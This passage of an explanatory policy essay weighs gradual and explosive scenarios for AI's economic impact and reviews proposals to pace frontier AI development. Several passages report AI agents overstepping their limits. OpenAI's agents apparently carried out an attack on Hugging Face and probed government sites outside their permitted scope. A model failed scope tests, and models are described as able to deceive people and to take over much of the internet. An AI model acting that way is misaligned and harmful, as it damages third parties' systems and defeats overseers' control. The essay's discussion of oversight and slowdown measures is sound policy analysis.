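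Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults similar questions in August 2026. The median respondent expected people to use AI for 40 percent of the work it can do, and expected it to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third. When the researchers put these answers into their model, GDP in 2030 came out about 10 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. But about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, and around 10 percent had views in line with the extreme scenario.

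Some survey answers suggest that many people don't follow the technology closely. Only 24 percent thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product as well as a professional, while 12 percent thought it could already make a Nobel-level discovery. The survey is a poor guide to what will happen, though it is useful for judging what the public will find surprising.

### Why quiet figures fit both views

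Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people used it for 10 percent of that work, so it was involved in only 1.4 percent of all tasks. With the productivity gains from their modest and extreme scenarios, the formula gives a total increase in the economy's productivity of 0.25 to 0.4 percent. An effect this small would not be visible in the official data, even if all users were very satisfied with AI.

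The next table follows the share of tasks done with AI along the paper's growth curves.

| Start of year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2027, GDP in the extreme scenario is less than 2 percent higher than in the modest one. Economists would struggle to detect that difference, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. Since 2019, faster productivity growth has raised output per hour about 5 percent above the earlier trend. AI can't explain the part of that gain that came before people used it.

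Recent economic growth matches the extreme scenario, but this may be a coincidence. For that scenario, the paper's formulas imply growth of roughly 4 percent a year in late 2026 if unemployment stays normal, about what the government reported for the third quarter. Data-centre construction and a correction to software prices could produce the same growth, and the economy grew only half as fast the quarter before.

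Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to show which path the economy is on, though other shocks could hide the early signs, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). By the start of 2028, AI does more than three times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, a difference that surveys of companies and data on office jobs should detect. Those data would show how fast AI was spreading through the economy, but not whether AI research was speeding itself up, because a very large added workforce could produce the same boom.

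## What does each view imply for society's choices?

If the added-workforce view is right, governments will have years to adapt to AI, and its benefits to people will depend mostly on training, competition and the removal of bottlenecks. If the acceleration view is right, governments need to prepare before an explosion starts, because years' worth of AI progress could happen before a new law takes effect. Some measures make sense on both views, and these are the easiest to justify while nobody knows which view is right.

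### If AI acts like a larger workforce

On this view, a government has little reason to slow AI development, but it shouldn't expect better models alone to bring the benefits. If AI already did half of all research for free, as in the earlier example, a better AI would add nothing. Reforms that doubled the speed of the human half, including clinical trials, laboratory work and approvals, would double total research effort. The policy ideas that Anthropic has gathered with outside economists fall into nine categories, including permit reform, training, taxes and social services.

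Workers would have time to adjust, but the adjustment could still be painful and could easily outlast the careers of the people it hurts. Leicht and Ball note in *Betting on Humans* that wages stagnated and working hours rose in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, and that conditions took more than a century to settle.

Governments may therefore need to support incomes even without an explosion. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, assesses eleven policies on whether each would protect people's welfare and democratic influence, whether it would work across different scenarios, and whether a government could carry it out.

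A Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that hardly needs human labour. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, as the choice governments would regret least. An automated multi-agent system assessed the measures, so the recommendation depends on the quality of its evaluations.

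Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose earnings fall below a certain level. Suppose it guarantees $15,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $15,000, someone who earns $20,000 gets another $5,000, and the payments stop at $30,000. Payments rise without a new law if AI destroys jobs, and stay low if it doesn't.

Paying for this could be harder than designing it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is about a third higher than without AI, but workers' share of income falls so far that their total pay hardly changes. Nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by about 80 percent. A government that relied on taxing wages would collect roughly the same as before while many more people needed help, so it would have to tax capital more.

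Countries without large AI companies would have less of that capital to tax. Mint's *Safety net cue* calculates that paying 1,000 rupees a month to every Indian adult below the income-tax threshold would cost more than 11 trillion rupees a year, which it considers unaffordable for now. It also reports that Anthropic has committed 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $50 billion for every trillion dollars of the company's value, enough for a single payment of about $150 to each American.

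Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did, and they recommend making society more resilient. They argue that governments can't predict every harm and should therefore get better at noticing and absorbing harms of many kinds. They favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

They also want many defences to sit outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud across millions of messages. The July attack on Hugging Face gives this idea some support, because the company's defences helped expose the attack, though they didn't prevent it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face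 Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies. Such limits are hard to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and if everyone depends on a few models, a flaw in one can affect everybody. They prefer competition and openly available models, which would also stop a few companies from controlling most of the new workforce. This is good advice if AI improves steadily, but it makes AI harder to slow down if that becomes necessary.

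### If AI research speeds itself up

Laws take a long time to come into force. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced AI models, in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). If AI advanced ten times as fast as it does now, it would make more than ten years of progress, at today's pace, during a delay that long.

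Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures now and put them into effect as evidence comes in. Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies, which use their best systems internally before anyone else sees them. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this internal research or don't specify what to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and any incidents with internal systems. Outside inspectors could also work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants and large banks.

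The second priority is to be able to control the pace and direction of an explosion. A government could require good monitoring before a company automates more of its research, or limit how fast capabilities may rise. It could arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to test some systems on networks with no outside connection. It could also use prizes and tax incentives to direct AI towards safety research and treatments for neglected diseases. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite.

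The third is to help society adapt. Governments would need emergency plans for sudden job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. Retraining would be far too slow if office jobs disappeared within a year or two, but a negative income tax could support people in time if it were already in place.

An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but the dangers might arrive first. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient, so governments would need to fund medical defences in advance. Zvi reports that the United States now has a national policy for screening nucleic acids. This screening is meant to stop people from ordering the genetic material for a dangerous virus.

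Power could also become concentrated much faster. If progress were ten times faster, a company or country with a six-week lead would be ahead by 60 weeks of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Within a country, AI could replace many of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power. Chan and colleagues recommend giving citizens and civil society access to AI that can help them uncover abuses, and having countries agree on how to share information about incidents.

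### Should companies slow down?

AI can be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. In 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents repeatedly acted outside their permitted scope (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

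The attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing contribution to AI research persuaded Anthropic's chief executive to call for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one behind that attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

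His September plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei's essay links to an open letter, also called "pacing the frontier", from employees of leading AI companies. The letter shows that some employees share outside critics' concern about the pace, though many of them presumably own stock in companies that would lose money from a slowdown.

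At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the rules would cover only companies building the most advanced models, and that states could add stricter rules.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a model's risks before training or internal use, as well as before release |
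| Testing and audits | Have officials or licensed outsiders test models, and let regulators block dangerous ones |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's |
| Speed limit | Make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work |
| Pacing | Let regulators block models whose capabilities pass set thresholds without matching improvements in safety |

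The speed limit could greatly slow an explosion. In the earlier example with three-month rounds of improvement, a company had to make its software about 100 times as good in each round to sustain ten times today's pace. If each round also included a wait of 60 to 90 days, the software would have to become 2,000 to 10,000 times as good. But companies could keep using older models for research during the wait, or make many small improvements that never count as "much more capable". The pacing principle also needs thresholds, and Amodei hasn't proposed any figures.

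Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model for research into more capable ones. In the example above, that wait would raise the required improvement from 100-fold to only about 200-fold.

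The training delay is small too. At the doubled speed METR measured, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks of the year and still make almost 1.8 times the previous year's progress. It hasn't stopped all work, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original start date. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. But the company had already disclosed a training delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes it postponed something. Embedded evaluators could check future delays if they were free to publish their findings.

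OpenAI responded to Amodei's second essay within hours. UA.News reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. According to Zvi, OpenAI had already suggested using perplexity to track the pace of progress. Perplexity is a version of the loss that can be read as the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Under the re-estimated scaling formula, 100 times GPT-4's compute would lower it from about 6.7 to 6.4. Perplexity is easy to measure, but a speed limit based on it would miss most of what models gain from reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

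President Trump opposes a slowdown. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* reports that he made this vow in September. Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* reports that he rejected other guardrails. His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, ETV Bharat reports, and the White House accord that six of them signed is voluntary. Slowing down would delay AI's benefits and could let other countries catch up, which also worries Amodei. But even a strong, smart president can't respond to a danger that companies haven't disclosed.

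Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, pointing out that Meta delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which no law required, supports his view. However, delaying a release wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally when they attacked. A company that holds back its own model also can't stop less careful rivals from going ahead.

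Others think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would have America continue its research as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

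The disagreement depends heavily on how hard it is to make a very capable AI safe. Amodei's plan might be enough if this takes a year or two of good engineering. But if it takes a decade, a slowdown only in democratic countries would leave the problem unsolved when other countries caught up.

### Choosing without knowing which view is right

The table shows how the main measures would do on each view.

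| Measure | If AI acts like a larger workforce | If AI research speeds itself up |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and embedded evaluators | Cheap, and could catch agents acting outside their permitted scope | Essential for noticing an explosion early |
| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | Worthwhile | Worthwhile, but only if ready in advance |
| Negative income tax | Helps people who lose work | Could respond in time if already in place |
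| Faster trials and permits | A major source of gains | Speeds up cures but doesn't make AI safer |
| Retraining | Pays off over many years | Probably too slow |
| Open models and more competitors | Spread the gains | Limit any one company's power but make a slowdown harder to enforce |
| A 60-to-90-day wait between models | Delays some benefits slightly | Buys time in every round |
| A long international pause | Delays benefits by years | Could prevent a catastrophe if countries comply |

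The first three measures are worth taking now because they help on both views. Speeding up trials and permits is also worthwhile where it doesn't make patients less safe. Open models and a long pause are harder choices, because either could do serious harm if the view behind it turned out to be wrong.

The main downside of preparing for an explosion that never comes would be delay. In the earlier example of a tenfold increase in researchers, a one-year delay would leave technology about 2 percent lower after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and only 0.6 percent lower after 30 years.

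A year's delay would be fatal for some patients. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Governments might also keep emergency powers over AI long after they were needed, or use them to protect favoured companies from competition.

The opposite mistake is to plan for gradual change and then face an intelligence explosion. Society would have to write its safety rules and build its defences while AI improved faster than officials could follow. Some of the damage, such as a loss of control over AI or a small group's seizure of power, might be permanent.

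Suppose such a catastrophe would permanently destroy half of the world's output. If a one-year delay reduced output ten years from now by 2 percent, it would be worth it, judged by output in that year, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 4 percentage points. Judged by output in 30 years, a reduction of just over 1 point would be enough. This calculation leaves out the patients who would die during the delay and the people a catastrophe would kill. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, but the reduction would be very small if only one company stopped or if researchers didn't use the time to make AI safer.

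Because it is so uncertain whether a long pause will be needed, governments have good reason to prepare for one before deciding whether to impose it. They could develop ways to verify that companies and other countries had slowed down, agree on what evidence would trigger a slowdown, and practise the decision in war games. If AI then progressed steadily, the preparation would be wasted, but society would lose far less than it would from a year without better AI.
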